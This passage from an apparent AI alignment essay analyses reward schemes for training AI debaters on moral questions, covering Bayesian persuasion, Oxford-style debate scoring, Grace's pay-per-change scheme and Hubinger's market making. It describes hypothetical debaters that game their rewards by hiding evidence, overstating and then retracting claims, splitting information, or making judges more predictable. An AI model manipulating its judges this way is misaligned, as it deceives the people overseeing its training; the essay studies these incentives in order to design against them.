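A debater that can't choose its side may still be able to choose how strong a claim to make. Suppose a judge has a credence of 0.05 that eating meat is always wrong, 0.40 that it is often wrong and 0.95 that it is sometimes wrong. The credences have to rise in this order because each claim implies the next. With a verdict reward, the debater should argue only that eating meat is sometimes wrong and win at once. With a shift reward, "sometimes" is the worst choice because the judge's credence in it can rise by only 0.05. The debater will choose "always" over "often" if it expects to move the judge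 further on that claim, as it would if its best arguments were against killing animals at all rather than against how farmers treat them.

Vague wording gives a debater an easier way to earn a shift. If the claim is "eating meat is wrong", the judge might read it as "always wrong" before the debate and report 0.05. The debater then explains that the claim doesn't cover people who would otherwise starve. The judge now reads it as "often wrong" and reports 0.40. The debater has earned 0.35 without changing the judge's moral views. Developers can prevent this by settling the exact wording before they ask for p0 and repeating it when they ask for p1.

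Irving and colleagues suggested discouraging overstatement in a different way, by having debaters say how confident they are in each point. The opponent can then attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. This would let a debater raise an unusual argument against eating meat without pretending that it settles the matter. But the researchers warned that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, and that the idea needed testing.

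The two rewards have similar effects on which judge a debater would choose. A debater arguing that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong would pick Ines under a verdict reward, since she starts at 0.90. If its argument adds 1 to anyone's log-odds, it moves her by only 0.06 but moves Mara by 0.20, from 0.20 to 0.40. The shift reward would be largest with a judge who starts at 0.38 and ends at 0.62. Under that reward, a debater that could choose its audience would look for people who are slightly against its claim and open to persuasion. This could matter if an AI system decides which of its users to raise a subject with.

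Developers can choose a balanced panel of judges. With one judge at 0.20 and another at 0.80, each side starts with one supporter. Equally strong arguments then have the same effect for either side, so a debater gains nothing by picking one side over the other. But a panel balanced on eating chicken won't be balanced on caged hens or pets, so balancing doesn't stop the debater from moving to a different claim. Some claims have no balanced panel because almost everybody agrees about them.

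The shift reward also has a ceiling when almost everybody agrees. If the judge starts with 0.95 confidence in a claim, a debater defending it can gain at most 0.05 but can lose 0.95. This doesn't change the debater's best argument if developers assign the claim, but a debater with a choice would avoid it, even if the claim is true and the judge needs to hear it defended. One remedy is to divide the shift by the largest possible gain, but this creates the distortions described earlier. A cruder remedy is to hold debates only on claims that start between 0.20 and 0.80. That rules out truisms and most outlandish claims, but it also rules out debate on any seriously mistaken moral view that the judge is nearly certain is right.

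### How much evidence to reveal

A debater who can't choose the claim, the wording or the judge may still control what the judge sees. Economists have studied this problem since Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) published *Bayesian Persuasion*. In their main example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict a defendant. The judge starts with a credence of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty and convicts if it reaches 0.5. The prosecutor decides what to investigate, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but must report all the findings. The judge knows all this and updates correctly.

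The judge always acquits if the prosecutor investigates nothing, and convicts 30% of the time if the investigation always reveals the truth. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge's credence that an incriminated defendant is guilty is then exactly 0.5, so the judge convicts, provided that ties go to the prosecutor. The prosecutor wins 60% of the time, although the judge knows that 70% of defendants are innocent.

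No investigation can do better. A rational judge's credences must average 0.3 across the possible findings, by the martingale property, and the judge convicts only when the credence is at least 0.5. The chance of conviction therefore can't exceed 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. Reaching 0.6 requires a credence of exactly 0.5 at every conviction and 0 at every acquittal.

We can use the same reasoning to work out what a debater would reveal under each of the other rewards. The table gives the average reward for three plans when the judge's confidence starts at 0.3.

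| Reward | Reveal nothing | Leave the judge at 0 or 0.5 | Reveal everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, with ties to the debater | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Final credence | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Signed shift | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Base-2 logarithm of the final credence | −1.74 | −∞ | −∞ |
| Movement | 0 | 0.24 | 0.42 |

If the judge is rational, their final credence averages 0.3 whatever the debater reveals, and the signed shift averages zero. A debater rewarded on either measure therefore can't gain on average by hiding or revealing evidence. Any extra reward has to come from the judge's errors, such as forgetting to ask what the debater left out. This is reassuring if judges are nearly rational, but if they aren't, training will reward the debater for finding their mistakes.

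Under the logarithmic reward, the debater should say nothing. Losing credence lowers its reward more than gaining the same amount raises it, so any plan that leaves the judge's credence uncertain lowers the average reward. For example, leaving the judge at 0.1 or 0.5 with equal chances gives an average of −2.16, compared with −1.74 for silence. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that revealing nothing is best whenever the reward curves downwards like this, and revealing everything whenever it curves upwards.

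The human debaters in Michael and colleagues' short-story experiment competed on this kind of score. If neither had known the right answer, both would have done best to leave the judge's confidence at 0.5, for a score of −1. A debate that moved it to 0.1 or 0.9 with equal chances would have given each an average of −1.74. But the debaters had read the story, so the one with the right answer had good reason to produce the evidence. On a moral question, two debaters who both doubt that they would win could prefer a debate that leaves the judge undecided.

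Movement is the only reward in the table under which the debater does best by revealing everything. The judge ends at 1 with probability 0.3, moving by 0.7, and at 0 with probability 0.7, moving by 0.3. The average movement is therefore 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.42. This result depends on the judge moving only when the evidence justifies it. If the judge overreacts, the debater can also earn reward by shocking or confusing them.

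### What "true" means in a moral case

The prosecutor's evidence depends on whether the defendant is guilty. It's less obvious what the evidence in a moral debate could depend on.

The model still applies to moral questions that depend on facts. If a judge thinks that eating chicken is wrong if and only if chickens suffer badly, the judge's 0.3 is an ordinary credence about whether they do. A debater could then commission a study of chickens' brains designed to find signs of suffering too easily.

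When people agree on the facts but still disagree morally, Lenman's account is more useful. It lets "true" mean that the judge would accept the claim after hearing every argument and thinking it over. A debater then reveals everything by letting the judge hear all the arguments, and hides things by stopping early or leaving out the objections.

The judge might still be uncertain after hearing every argument. Suppose hearing them all would leave the judge's confidence at 0.6 with probability 0.4 and at 0.1 with probability 0.6, which still averages 0.3. A debater rewarded for verdicts wins 40% of the time if it lets the judge hear everything. By leaving out some objections, it can bring the judge to exactly 0.5 half the time and to 0.1 the other half, and win 50% of the time. The incentive to hide arguments is smaller than in the courtroom example but doesn't disappear. If the judge's final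 view depends on the order of the arguments, there is no single final view to treat as the truth in this model.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume that the prosecutor can't distort or conceal a result after seeing it. An AI debater usually can, and it may know the strongest objection before it starts writing. Their model, in which the prosecutor doubles the conviction rate without lying, is therefore best read as a lower limit on how much a debater could sway a judge.

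### What an opponent can force into the open

An opponent can undo the prosecutor's plan. If the incriminating result leaves the judge's probability of guilt at exactly 0.5, silence means a conviction, so the defence loses nothing by revealing the rest of the truth. Half the defendants in this position are innocent, and full disclosure acquits them. The prosecutor's success rate falls from 60% to 30%, the same as if all the evidence had been disclosed at the start.

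Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016) prove a general version of this in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*. In their model, adding competitors never makes the possible outcomes less informative. If the competitors' interests are directly opposed and their rewards are far enough from linear, they reveal the whole truth in every equilibrium. The proof assumes each side can investigate anything, including exactly what the other side left out. Ravindran and Cui (2020) get a very similar result in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* when each side must investigate independently. With only two possibilities, such as guilty and innocent, the two sides always reveal the truth unless both are indifferent to what the judge learns.

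Debaters paid on the final credence or the signed shift are indifferent in this way. With a rational judge, the average final credence is 0.3 for one side and 0.7 for the other, whatever anyone reveals. It is an equilibrium for both debaters to reveal everything, but also for both to say nothing. The verdict reward gives a lone debater a reason to hide evidence, and then gives its opponent a reason to expose it. This is an advantage over plain credence, and a capped log-odds reward shares it because it isn't linear in credence either.

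Whether straight-line rewards encourage an opponent to supply missing evidence depends on how rational the judge is. Suppose the judge forgets to allow for missing evidence and settles on a credence of 0.6 when 0.5 would be right. An opponent rewarded on credence can then gain 0.1 on average by supplying that evidence, so it is no longer indifferent about doing so. Straight-line rewards therefore encourage an opponent to correct the judge's mistakes, but they give no further reason to bring out evidence that a rational judge hasn't seen.

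Competition may also fail to help when the debaters have few options. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) show in *Competition in Persuasion* that competition's effect is ambiguous in general and depends on what information each side can choose to provide. Ravindran and Cui found that even directly opposed persuaders can reveal less than a single persuader would if they can choose from only a few kinds of investigation. A debater may be similarly limited if it has 200 words per turn or can't find the missing argument.

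In the laboratory, people behave roughly as the theory predicts. Another paper called *Competition in Persuasion* (Wu and Ye, 2021) compared a single persuader with two competing persuaders who took turns in public. Single persuaders sent deliberately noisy evidence, and the people receiving it followed their suggestions. Competing persuaders revealed more in total. The experiment used a version of the economists' game, so it tests how people respond to these incentives, but not whether they respond the same way with moral arguments.

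### Gambling and protecting a lead

The reward also affects how much risk a debater takes. Suppose the debater can choose between a careful argument that leaves the judge's credence unchanged and a bold one that is equally likely to raise or lower it by 0.25. The average credence is the same for both. The table shows the average reward for each argument when the debater is behind (credence 0.3) and when it is ahead (credence 0.7).

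| Reward | Behind, careful | Behind, bold | Ahead, careful | Ahead, bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Final credence | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Log-odds | −0.85 | −1.37 | +0.85 | +1.37 |

With a verdict reward, a debater should take risks when it is behind and play safe when it is ahead. Judges rarely start undecided on moral questions, so most debates will begin with one side ahead and the other behind. The side that agrees with the judge can win by wasting time, raising side issues and avoiding memorable arguments. The other side has reason to try a stunt, as in the earlier example with Mara.

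With log-odds, the advice in this example is reversed. The debater should be careful when it is behind and bold when it is ahead, because credences near 1 earn so much. If it has any chance of making the judge nearly certain, it should gamble even when it is behind. Staying silent when the judge's credence is 0.3 earns −0.85. A plan that leaves the judge at either 0.1 or 0.99, with an average of 0.3, earns −0.67. If the upper credence is 0.999 instead, the plan earns −0.17, and at 0.9999 it earns +0.34. Each additional nine in the upper credence adds about 0.5 to the average reward while barely changing what the judge believes. On a moral question, this would train debaters to push judges who are already confident towards complete certainty.

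Developers could largely solve the problem with a cap that treats every credence above 0.95 as 0.95 and every credence below 0.05 as 0.05. From a start of 0.3, the best possible gamble would then earn only about 0.04 more than silence, compared with 0.68 under a cap at 0.999. The cap has little downside for moral questions, since few judges could say what distinguishes a credence of 0.95 from one of 0.99. It doesn't fix the verdict reward, which is already flat on either side of 0.5 and causes trouble because it jumps at 0.5.

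### Rewarding a debater for predicting the judge

Rewarding debaters for honest forecasts would not reliably avoid these incentives. Each debater would state the probability that the judge will accept its claim, and developers would score that forecast with a proper scoring rule. Such a rule encourages honesty only if the forecaster can't affect the outcome, but a debater's job is to influence the judge.

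Suppose the judge is equally likely to accept or reject the claim. An honest forecast of 0.5 earns −1 on average under the base-2 logarithmic rule. If the debater can make the judge 90% likely to accept, an honest forecast of 0.9 earns −0.47 on average. Making the judge 90% likely to reject would earn just as much, so the debater might even sabotage its own case. The debater gains by making the judge more predictable, and a judge with extreme views is easier to predict than a thoughtful one.

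The forecasts may not be honest either. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that for any proper scoring rule there are cases in which the best-scoring forecast doesn't match what the forecaster expects after making it. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common. For yes-or-no outcomes, they show how to design rules that bring the best forecast arbitrarily close to honest if the forecaster's influence on the outcome is limited. They prove this is impossible with three or more outcomes, as when a judge chooses between "always wrong", "sometimes wrong" and "never wrong".

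*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without the care and a 20% chance with it. The predictor scores best by reporting exactly 70%, because the patient then gets no extra care and will probably die, which makes the prediction fairly accurate. Under the logarithmic rule, this report scores about −0.64. A report just above 70% would score about −1.49, even though the resulting care would save most of these patients.

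Hudson proposes asking two or more predictors what would happen under each possible decision, and rewarding each for how much better it does than the others. A predictor that makes the outcome easier to predict then gains nothing, because its rivals' scores rise by just as much. In small simulations, training on this difference also removed manipulation that a model had already learned. Two debaters could forecast against each other in this way, but Hudson's predictors influence the outcome only through their forecasts, while debaters also argue. A debater might therefore make the judge behave in a way that its opponent can't foresee.

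### Oxford-style debates

For years, human debaters have competed for something like the signed shift. In an Oxford-style debate, the audience votes for, against or undecided before the first speech and again after the last one. These votes, like verdicts, are less precise than credences. The side whose share of the vote grows more wins. *Conversational flow in Oxford-style debates* (2016) gives the example of a debate on whether millennials stand a chance, which one side won by gaining 20 percentage points to the other's 5.

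If the shift reward favours unpopular positions, the side with less support at the start should tend to win. The economist Robin Hanson found a strong effect of this kind in the first 27 debates held by Intelligence Squared US, now called Open to Debate. *Why Refuse To Debate*, on Overcoming Bias, reports that the less popular side almost always gained. Hanson concludes that a side with a lead should refuse to debate if it can do so without attracting attention. A debater rewarded for the shift and free to decline debates would learn to do the same.

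Later analyses of the same series found a weaker effect. In Open to Debate's *how to win at intelligence squared us* (2022), Lee Drutman examined 119 debates and found that unpopular positions tended to gain support and popular ones to lose it. Open to Debate reports that the effect was strongest in science and technology, while in politics and economics a popular position was about as likely to gain as an unpopular one. Audiences also moved further on science and technology, by a median of 15.3 points compared with 7.6 for politics, probably because they knew less about science and technology and had fewer loyalties to defend. Moral convictions seem more like political ones in this respect, although the second-largest swing in the series, 38 points, came in a debate about rationing care at the end of life, and the third-largest in one about college football.

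*Winning a Debate* covers 88 debates, mostly from the same series, and scores them in three ways. Under the official rule, neither side had a clear advantage when the proposal started with between 20% and 50% support. When it started with at least 60%, its opponents won six of seven debates. That is a very small sample, and the proposal's supporters didn't have a similar advantage when its opponents started with a large lead. When the winner was the side with more votes at the end, the initial favourite won nearly every time. This is the best evidence from human debates that scoring the final position mostly measures what the audience believed beforehand.

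The third method counts what share of the undecided voters and of the other side's supporters each team won over. This resembles dividing each side's gain by the most it could have gained. It overcorrected, so that any side starting with at least half the votes nearly always won. It disagreed with the official rule about a debate on legalising assisted suicide, in which support rose from 63% to 67% and opposition from 11% to 22%. The opponents won by the official rule, but the supporters had converted a larger share of both the undecided voters and the other side.

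The less popular side can gain more support even when both teams are equally persuasive. Suppose 60% of an audience start in favour, 20% start against and 20% are undecided. Each team converts a tenth of the other's supporters, and the undecided voters split equally. Support rises 6 points to 66% and opposition rises 14 points to 34%, so the opponents win on change in vote share. Noise in the first vote would add to their advantage through regression to the mean.

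In *Debating Economics* (Marginal Revolution, 2009), Alex Tabarrok doubts that ordinary conversion explains the pattern, because opinion in the wider world doesn't drift towards an even split. Tabarrok suspects that many people who vote "undecided" at first are lying. In a debate on whether it is wrong to pay for sex, about 30% of the audience claimed to be undecided, and Tabarrok finds it hard to believe that so many had reached no view in years and then reached one that evening. Some probably did have a view already, but a person with a credence of 0.45 could honestly vote "undecided" and then choose a side after a small change in credence, so these votes don't prove that anyone lied.

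People do sometimes propose to lie, however. The Soho Forum in New York uses the same rule, and its director, Gene Epstein, explains in *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results* that people can cheat by voting against their real opinion first and for it afterwards. Before one debate, a newsletter supporting the negative side called on its readers to do this, and the negative side won by 2.43 percentage points. Each false first vote moves one vote from the cheat's own side to the other, which changes the final margin by two votes, so cheating by little more than 1% of the audience would have been enough to produce that result. Epstein saw no evidence that it happened and believes that cheats on both sides usually cancel out. He treats any margin under five points as a tie, which made 14 of the forum's first 60 debates ties.

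Judges in a training run have less reason to care who wins, but a judge with strong moral views may want to help one side. Locking p0 before the first speech doesn't prevent this if the judge lied about p0. Developers could ask each judge about many moral claims well in advance, without revealing which one will be debated. A judge who wanted to cheat would then have to lie about all of them and risk helping the wrong side.

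Bryan Caplan, who won an Oxford-style debate on immigration, calls the scoring rule deeply flawed in Bet On It's *Krikorian-Caplan Debate Results*. Caplan says a debater whose position has no supporters at the start can't lose. This is true of the signed shift, since a credence of 0 can't fall, but not quite true of audience votes, because the other side could still win over all the undecided voters. Caplan also believes the most effective arguments are new to the audience but sound good immediately. The first vote would already reflect familiar arguments, and the audience wouldn't follow difficult ones. A debater trained on the shift would have the same reason to look for arguments that are new, easy to follow and pleasant to agree with.

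Swapping sides removes the underdog's advantage from comparisons between debaters. If an unpopular side gets an extra 0.06 from noise or novelty, both debaters get it once. With human judges, developers can divide a panel at random and have each half hear a different assignment of sides. They also need to swap who speaks last. When the debaters in Carro and colleagues' moral debates took turns, the second speaker won significantly more often in all but one pairing of models. The researchers couldn't reverse those transcripts, because the second speaker's replies depended on the earlier speeches. In other debates, both models wrote at the same time, and the judge could read their arguments in either order.

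## Paying for every change of mind

A lone debater rewarded for moving a rational judge's confidence does best by showing the judge everything. The researcher Katja Grace applies the same idea to questioning liars in *How to buy a truth from a liar*. A buyer wants the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether to follow a certain plan. An informant has plenty of evidence, but the buyer doesn't trust the informant to show all of it. The buyer can't pay extra for true answers without already knowing which answers are true. Grace proposes that the buyer pay the informant every time the buyer changes their mind within a fixed period.

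The argument runs as follows:

1. The buyer can check that each piece of evidence is real, so the informant can hide evidence but not fake it.
2. By choosing what to show, the informant can probably make a case for either answer.
3. Suppose the informant is about to stop while the buyer holds the wrong answer.
4. Showing the remaining evidence would change the buyer's mind once more and earn another payment.
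5. An informant who wants as much money as possible therefore stops only when the buyer holds the right answer, even if some evidence is still hidden.

"Right" here has to mean the answer that all of the informant's evidence supports. Grace adds that the buyer doesn't need to follow the evidence perfectly, as long as seeing all of it might change their mind. That possibility gives the informant a reason to continue, but a buyer who would change their mind only one time in ten will still be wrong the other nine times.

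A buyer could also cheat by changing their mind without admitting it. Grace would prevent this by making the buyer commit to act or bet on whatever position they officially hold when the period ends. Grace thinks the scheme works even for "ought" questions, and that the informant doesn't have to understand or share the buyer's values.

### The scheme on a moral question

Grace is partly right about "ought" questions. Mara's view of factory-farmed chicken depends partly on how the chickens live. An informant who doesn't care about chickens can still show her the studies, because the informant only has to find out what changes her mind.

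Mara can check that a study exists and that it covered as many birds as reported, but she can't verify an argument in the same way. Anyone who claims that death harms only creatures with plans for the future has made a real argument, and Mara still has to work out whether it is a good one. A debater can therefore make as many bad arguments as it likes without breaking Grace's rule.

Arguments also differ from evidence in that they may never run out. Grace's fourth step assumes a fixed stock of evidence, and that the payments stop once the informant has shown it all. If a debater can always write another argument that changes Mara's mind, her last position is just the one she held when time ran out.

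The order of the arguments can matter even when the arguments are the same. Mara ended at 0.60 when she heard about the chickens' suffering first and at 0.13 when she heard about the farmers' livelihoods first. Only the first order changed her answer, so an informant paid by Grace's rule, which rewards changes of mind, would choose it. But the number of times she changes her mind doesn't show which order is better.

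The commitment is also harder to arrange, because nobody can settle a bet on whether eating chicken is wrong. Mara could agree that her final position will decide what she buys for the next year, but that position would then depend on the stakes as well as on her credence. This matters less in a training run, because judges don't pay the debaters with their own money and have little reason to hide a change of mind.

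Like the verdict reward, Grace's rule gives nothing for moving Mara's credence from 0.20 to 0.45. Developers who want to reward that shift have to base the reward on how much her credence changes.

### Reversals and small pieces

If developers reward signed shifts after every speech, the total reward is always the final credence minus the first, because every credence in between is added once and subtracted once. Movement, the size of each shift regardless of direction, doesn't cancel. When the judge in the earlier example goes from 0.5 to 0.8, back to 0.5, and up to 0.8 again, the signed shifts add up to 0.3, but the movement adds up to 0.9.

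| Step | Signed shift | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.8 | +0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 to 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | +0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | +0.3 | 0.9 |

Each further round trip adds 0.6 to the movement without changing the net shift. A debater could produce these swings by making an argument, refuting it, and then refuting the refutation.

Paul Christiano, who helped propose debate, considered Grace's scheme but eventually rejected it for a related reason. He concluded that an informant who plans ahead would split its information into arbitrarily small pieces to earn the most money, as Evan Hubinger reports in *AI safety via market making* (2020).

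For example, suppose Tom starts at 0.48, and an informant has one piece of evidence that adds 2 to his log-odds and another that subtracts 1. If the informant shows him each piece whole, Tom changes his answer once and ends at about 0.72. If it instead cuts each piece into ten equal parts, one favourable part takes Tom from 0.48 to 0.53, and two unfavourable parts bring him back. The informant can do this five times before the unfavourable parts run out, and then show the remaining favourable parts. Tom again ends at about 0.72, but he has changed his answer 11 times. With smaller parts, he would change it more often.

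Rewarding total movement instead of the number of changes of mind removes most of this gain. Tom's total movement is at most 0.69 when the informant shows the evidence whole, and 0.73 when it shows the parts in the order above. In log-odds, it is exactly 3 either way. If all the evidence points in one direction, splitting it up earns the informant nothing extra.

A debater rewarded for every change in the judge's confidence still gains by splitting up a piece of information that contains both a claim and its correction. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, give an example in which an event has a probability of 0.1. A striking claim raises it to 0.4, but the claim together with its proper context raises it only to 0.2. A seller paid according to how much the buyer immediately thinks the forecast has improved would leave out the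 context. The debater would include it, but only after the judge had reacted to the claim alone. The judge would then move by 0.3 and back by 0.2, for a total of 0.5, compared with 0.1 if the debater had given the claim and the context together. On a moral question, this debater would learn to overstate its claims and then partly retract them.

Rewarding every change in confidence lets a debater get a larger reward by moving even a perfectly rational judge in stages. If a debater settles a question in one step for a judge who starts at 0.5, the judge moves by 0.5. If the debater first brings the judge to 0.25 or 0.75 and then settles it, the average total movement is 0.625. A rational judge's squared movements add up, on average, to no more than their initial uncertainty, which is 0.25 here, so the average total movement can't exceed half the square root of the number of steps. That still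 allows up to 5 over 100 steps. Rewarding squared movement instead would cap the average total reward at 0.25 for rational judges, however many steps there were, but debaters could still get more from judges who swing too easily.

Another remedy is to avoid rewarding the same debater for both sides of a reversal. Christiano's Arbital post *Adversarial collaboration*, which draws on discussions with Grace, describes a setup in which one team proposes plans and another criticises them. If the first team's plan fails, Christiano would bring in a new team for the next round, so that no team gets a larger reward because its original plan failed.

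### Market making

Hubinger kept the idea of paying for changes of mind but moved the payment to a model that predicts the judge. The method, called market making, trains two AI models. For a yes-or-no question it works like this:

1. The predictor states the probability that the judge will accept the claim at the end.
2. The adversary writes an argument designed to move the predictor's estimate as far as possible in either direction.
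3. The predictor reads the argument and gives a new estimate.
4. They repeat this until the estimates stop changing.
5. The judge reads all the adversary's arguments and gives a final credence.

Training rewards the predictor for matching the judge's final credence and the adversary for how far each argument shifts the predictor's estimate. Developers then discard the adversary and use the predictor to answer questions. If training has worked, its answers match what the judge would think after hearing every relevant argument, without anyone having to make those arguments.

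The name comes from a comparison with betting markets. Suppose a share costs 20 cents and pays $1 if Mara ends up accepting the claim. A trader with an argument that would raise the probability to 0.45 can buy shares, make the argument, and expect a profit of 125%. A trader whose argument would lower it to 0.10 can buy the opposite share for 80 cents and expect 12.5%. If traders are free to do this and the price stays at 20 cents, none of them has an argument that would change it. Hubinger therefore treats a stable price as an estimate of the judge's reflective equilibrium. The price should also incorporate every persuasive position, whereas a debate covers only the two that the debaters defend.

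This works only if the adversary is myopic, meaning that it maximizes only the reward for its current argument. A myopic adversary trying to raise the estimate presents all its information for a higher estimate at once, because holding any back would lower its current reward. A far-sighted one would reveal its information a little at a time, as the informant did with Tom.

Hubinger accepts Christiano's objection but regards the need for myopia as "more of a feature than a bug". Other training methods also need systems that don't plan too far ahead. A debater, for example, has to plan within each debate but must not sacrifice one debate to gain an advantage in later ones, so an overseer would have to work out how far ahead it is planning. In market making, any planning beyond the current argument is a warning sign, and Hubinger expects that to be easier to detect.

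### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, liked the simplicity of looking for the point where a person stops changing their mind. But in the comments on Hubinger's post, Shah doubted that training would reach that point.

One doubt about market making is that it may need longer arguments than debate. Debaters can settle the sum of a long list of numbers by arguing about one half at a time. In market making, the judge has no reason to believe the adversary's claim about half the list, so the adversary has to go through every number. Hubinger replied that the adversary could quote the predictor's answer for each half. If the predictor is right about short lists, the judge only has to add two numbers, and correct answers build up from short lists to long ones.

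Shah objected that the judge would be relying on answers nobody had checked, many of which would be garbage early in training. Two wrong answers might even justify each other, as 2 + 5 = 8 and 8 − 5 = 2 do. Moral questions rarely have an obvious simpler case to start from, and moral arguments easily become circular. For example, someone might hold that animals' suffering counts for less because animals have a lower moral status, and that they have a lower status because their suffering counts for less.

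In another of Shah's examples, the predictor and the adversary can see how many coins have landed heads, but the judge can look at only one coin at a time. The judge estimates the number of heads by counting the heads seen so far and adding half the number of unseen coins. Suppose 600 of 1,000 coins are heads and the adversary has time to reveal ten. If it picks them at random, the judge's estimate starts at 500 and ends at 501 on average. The predictor's best answer is then 501, although it can see that the true number is 600.

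The adversary also has a reason to keep the predictor from settling on the final answer early. If the predictor always predicted the judge's final answer, its prediction would never change and the adversary would earn no reward. By revealing coins at random, the adversary shifts the prediction by about half a head each time. Shah concluded that training might never produce a predictor that gives the true answer from the start.

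Hubinger replied that an adversary that behaves randomly to stay unpredictable isn't myopic in the required sense, because it considers how its habits affect what the predictor learns. A myopic adversary takes the predictor as it is and looks for the argument that moves it most. Shah then asked how anyone would train such an adversary. Hubinger suggested ordinary reinforcement learning that rewards each step separately, which at least doesn't push the adversary away from myopia, along with tools for inspecting its reasoning, but said nobody knew whether this would work. Shah guessed that the predictor in the coin example would not learn to report the truth, even with unlimited training.

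Shah's most serious objection for moral questions is that there may be no answer to settle on. This happens if, for every answer the judge might give, the adversary can say something that moves the judge to another one. For example, suppose 100 numbers add up to about 1,000. The adversary could pick two of the largest, 20 and 30, claim it picked them at random, and so estimate the total at 2,500. Shah thinks arguments like this will usually be available, even against a correct answer.

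Hubinger answered that a bad argument does no lasting damage if another argument can expose it. The adversary might gain by using the misleading sample, but it would then gain again by revealing how it chose the numbers. The predictor would learn to expect this, and the misleading sample would no longer change its prediction. Shah pointed out that the exposing argument has to fit into the time available. Hubinger thought the adversary could save time by quoting the predictor on whether the judge should be convinced, but this again requires the judge to trust the predictor.

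### Whether moral views come to rest

Hubinger's answer assumes that bad arguments are easier to undo than good ones. This is plausible for the sampled numbers, because the judge can look at the list. That reason doesn't apply to Mara's arguments about suffering and livelihoods, since by assumption neither contains a mistake that the adversary could expose later.

Suppose both arguments always get made, and the predictor has learned to predict 0.60. The adversary can open with the livelihoods and move the prediction to 0.13. If the predictor learns to predict 0.13, the adversary can open with the suffering and move it back. The only stable prediction is halfway between them, at 0.365, with the adversary choosing each order half the time. A developer might mistake this for Mara's considered opinion, but she would never hold that view. It is the average of the two opinions she would reach after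 hearing the arguments in different orders.

Many moral views are probably more stable than this. However many debates she hears, Mara may stay equally sure that it is wrong to torture a dog for fun. But if she is merely stubborn and no argument ever moves her from 0.20, the predictor will learn to output 0.20, just as it would if she had reached that number by careful thought. Hubinger acknowledges that market making, like debate, could settle on a false view if false arguments convince people more than true ones.

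Developers also have to decide how small a change in the prediction counts as no change. Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tested market making with language models and stopped when the last three predictions lay within 0.2 of each other, or after ten predictions. Under that rule, successive predictions of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60 would count as equilibrium, even though they were rising steadily and the model's favored answer had just changed.

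The test covered 16 GPT, Qwen and Llama models, with the same model playing both parts. The adversary was told to write one sentence that would move the other copy's prediction as far as possible, without making anything up. Three of the five sets of questions were about ethics: one used dilemmas from online advice forums, and the others tested ordinary moral intuitions and judgements about fairness. The table shows the average gain in accuracy, in percentage points, from the models' first answers to their final ones.

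| Questions | GPT models | Qwen models | Llama models | Models that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum dilemmas (Scruples) | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 | 3 of 16 |
| Moral intuitions (ETHICS) | +1.8 | +6.1 | +0.7 | 5 of 16 |
| Fairness (ETHICS) | −1.0 | +10.0 | −0.9 | 7 of 16 |

Medium-sized models tended to gain the most. Gho and colleagues suggest that these models can follow the arguments but are still unsure enough to change their answers, while larger models are often right to begin with. They also report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate.

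These gains are little evidence about whether moral views settle, or about the incentives that worried Christiano and Shah. Gho and colleagues didn't train or reward the models, and no human judge took part. The adversary was only following an instruction, so it had no incentive to ration its information or become unpredictable. The study measured improvement from each model's first answer, so some of it may come from having more chances to think. On the ethics questions, an answer counted as right if it matched the one in the dataset. For a dilemma from an advice forum, this measures how well a model predicts what the forum's readers think. Some of the other questions, such as whether it was wrong to use dishwashing liquid to clean the dishes, were too easy to have much bearing on Mara's case.

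### Settling up after the debate

Reversals would be harmless if developers could wait to see who was right. Robin Hanson's market scoring rule, designed for forecasts, pays each person who changes a shared probability according to how much the change improved it. With the logarithmic score, raising the probability from 0.5 to 0.8 earns 0.68 if the event happens and loses 1.32 if it doesn't. Lowering it back to 0.5 loses 0.68 if the event happens and earns 1.32 if it doesn't. Moving from 0.5 to 0.8, back to 0.5 and up to 0.8 again therefore earns or loses the same total as moving from 0.5 to 0.8 once. A participant can't gain by going back and forth or by splitting one change into several. But the rule can't settle payments on moral questions, because it needs an event that either happens or doesn't.

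A bet can be settled by the judge's later opinion instead of by an outcome. In *Of arguments and wagers* (2014), Christiano imagines Alice and Bob trying to persuade Judy about the minimum wage. They bet on what Judy would believe after hearing their arguments. If one of them won't bet, Judy can treat the matter as settled without listening. If each accepts odds that imply a two-thirds chance of winning, she can bet against both, make a certain profit, and use it to pay for the time she spends listening. Christiano notes in a comment that this relies on one of the experts arguing for the truth.

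Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh use the later opinion to score every contribution, in a method they present as a generalisation of market making. Each copy of a model adds one piece of information. When nobody has anything worthwhile to add, the judge looks back and estimates how much each piece improved the decision, given everything that came afterwards. For a forecast scored by logarithms, the reward for moving the judge from q to r, when the judge finally settles on f, is:

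f × log(r / q) + (1 − f) × log((1 − r) / (1 − q))

In their example, the striking claim moved the judge from 0.1 to 0.4, and the context brought the judge back to 0.2. With base-2 logarithms and a final credence of 0.2, the claim earns −0.07 and the context earns +0.13. A reward for movement would have given the claim 0.3 and the context 0.2. The same formula would discourage stunts on moral questions. If a debater moves Mara from 0.20 to 0.45 and someone else's reply permanently returns her to 0.20, the debater loses 0.20.

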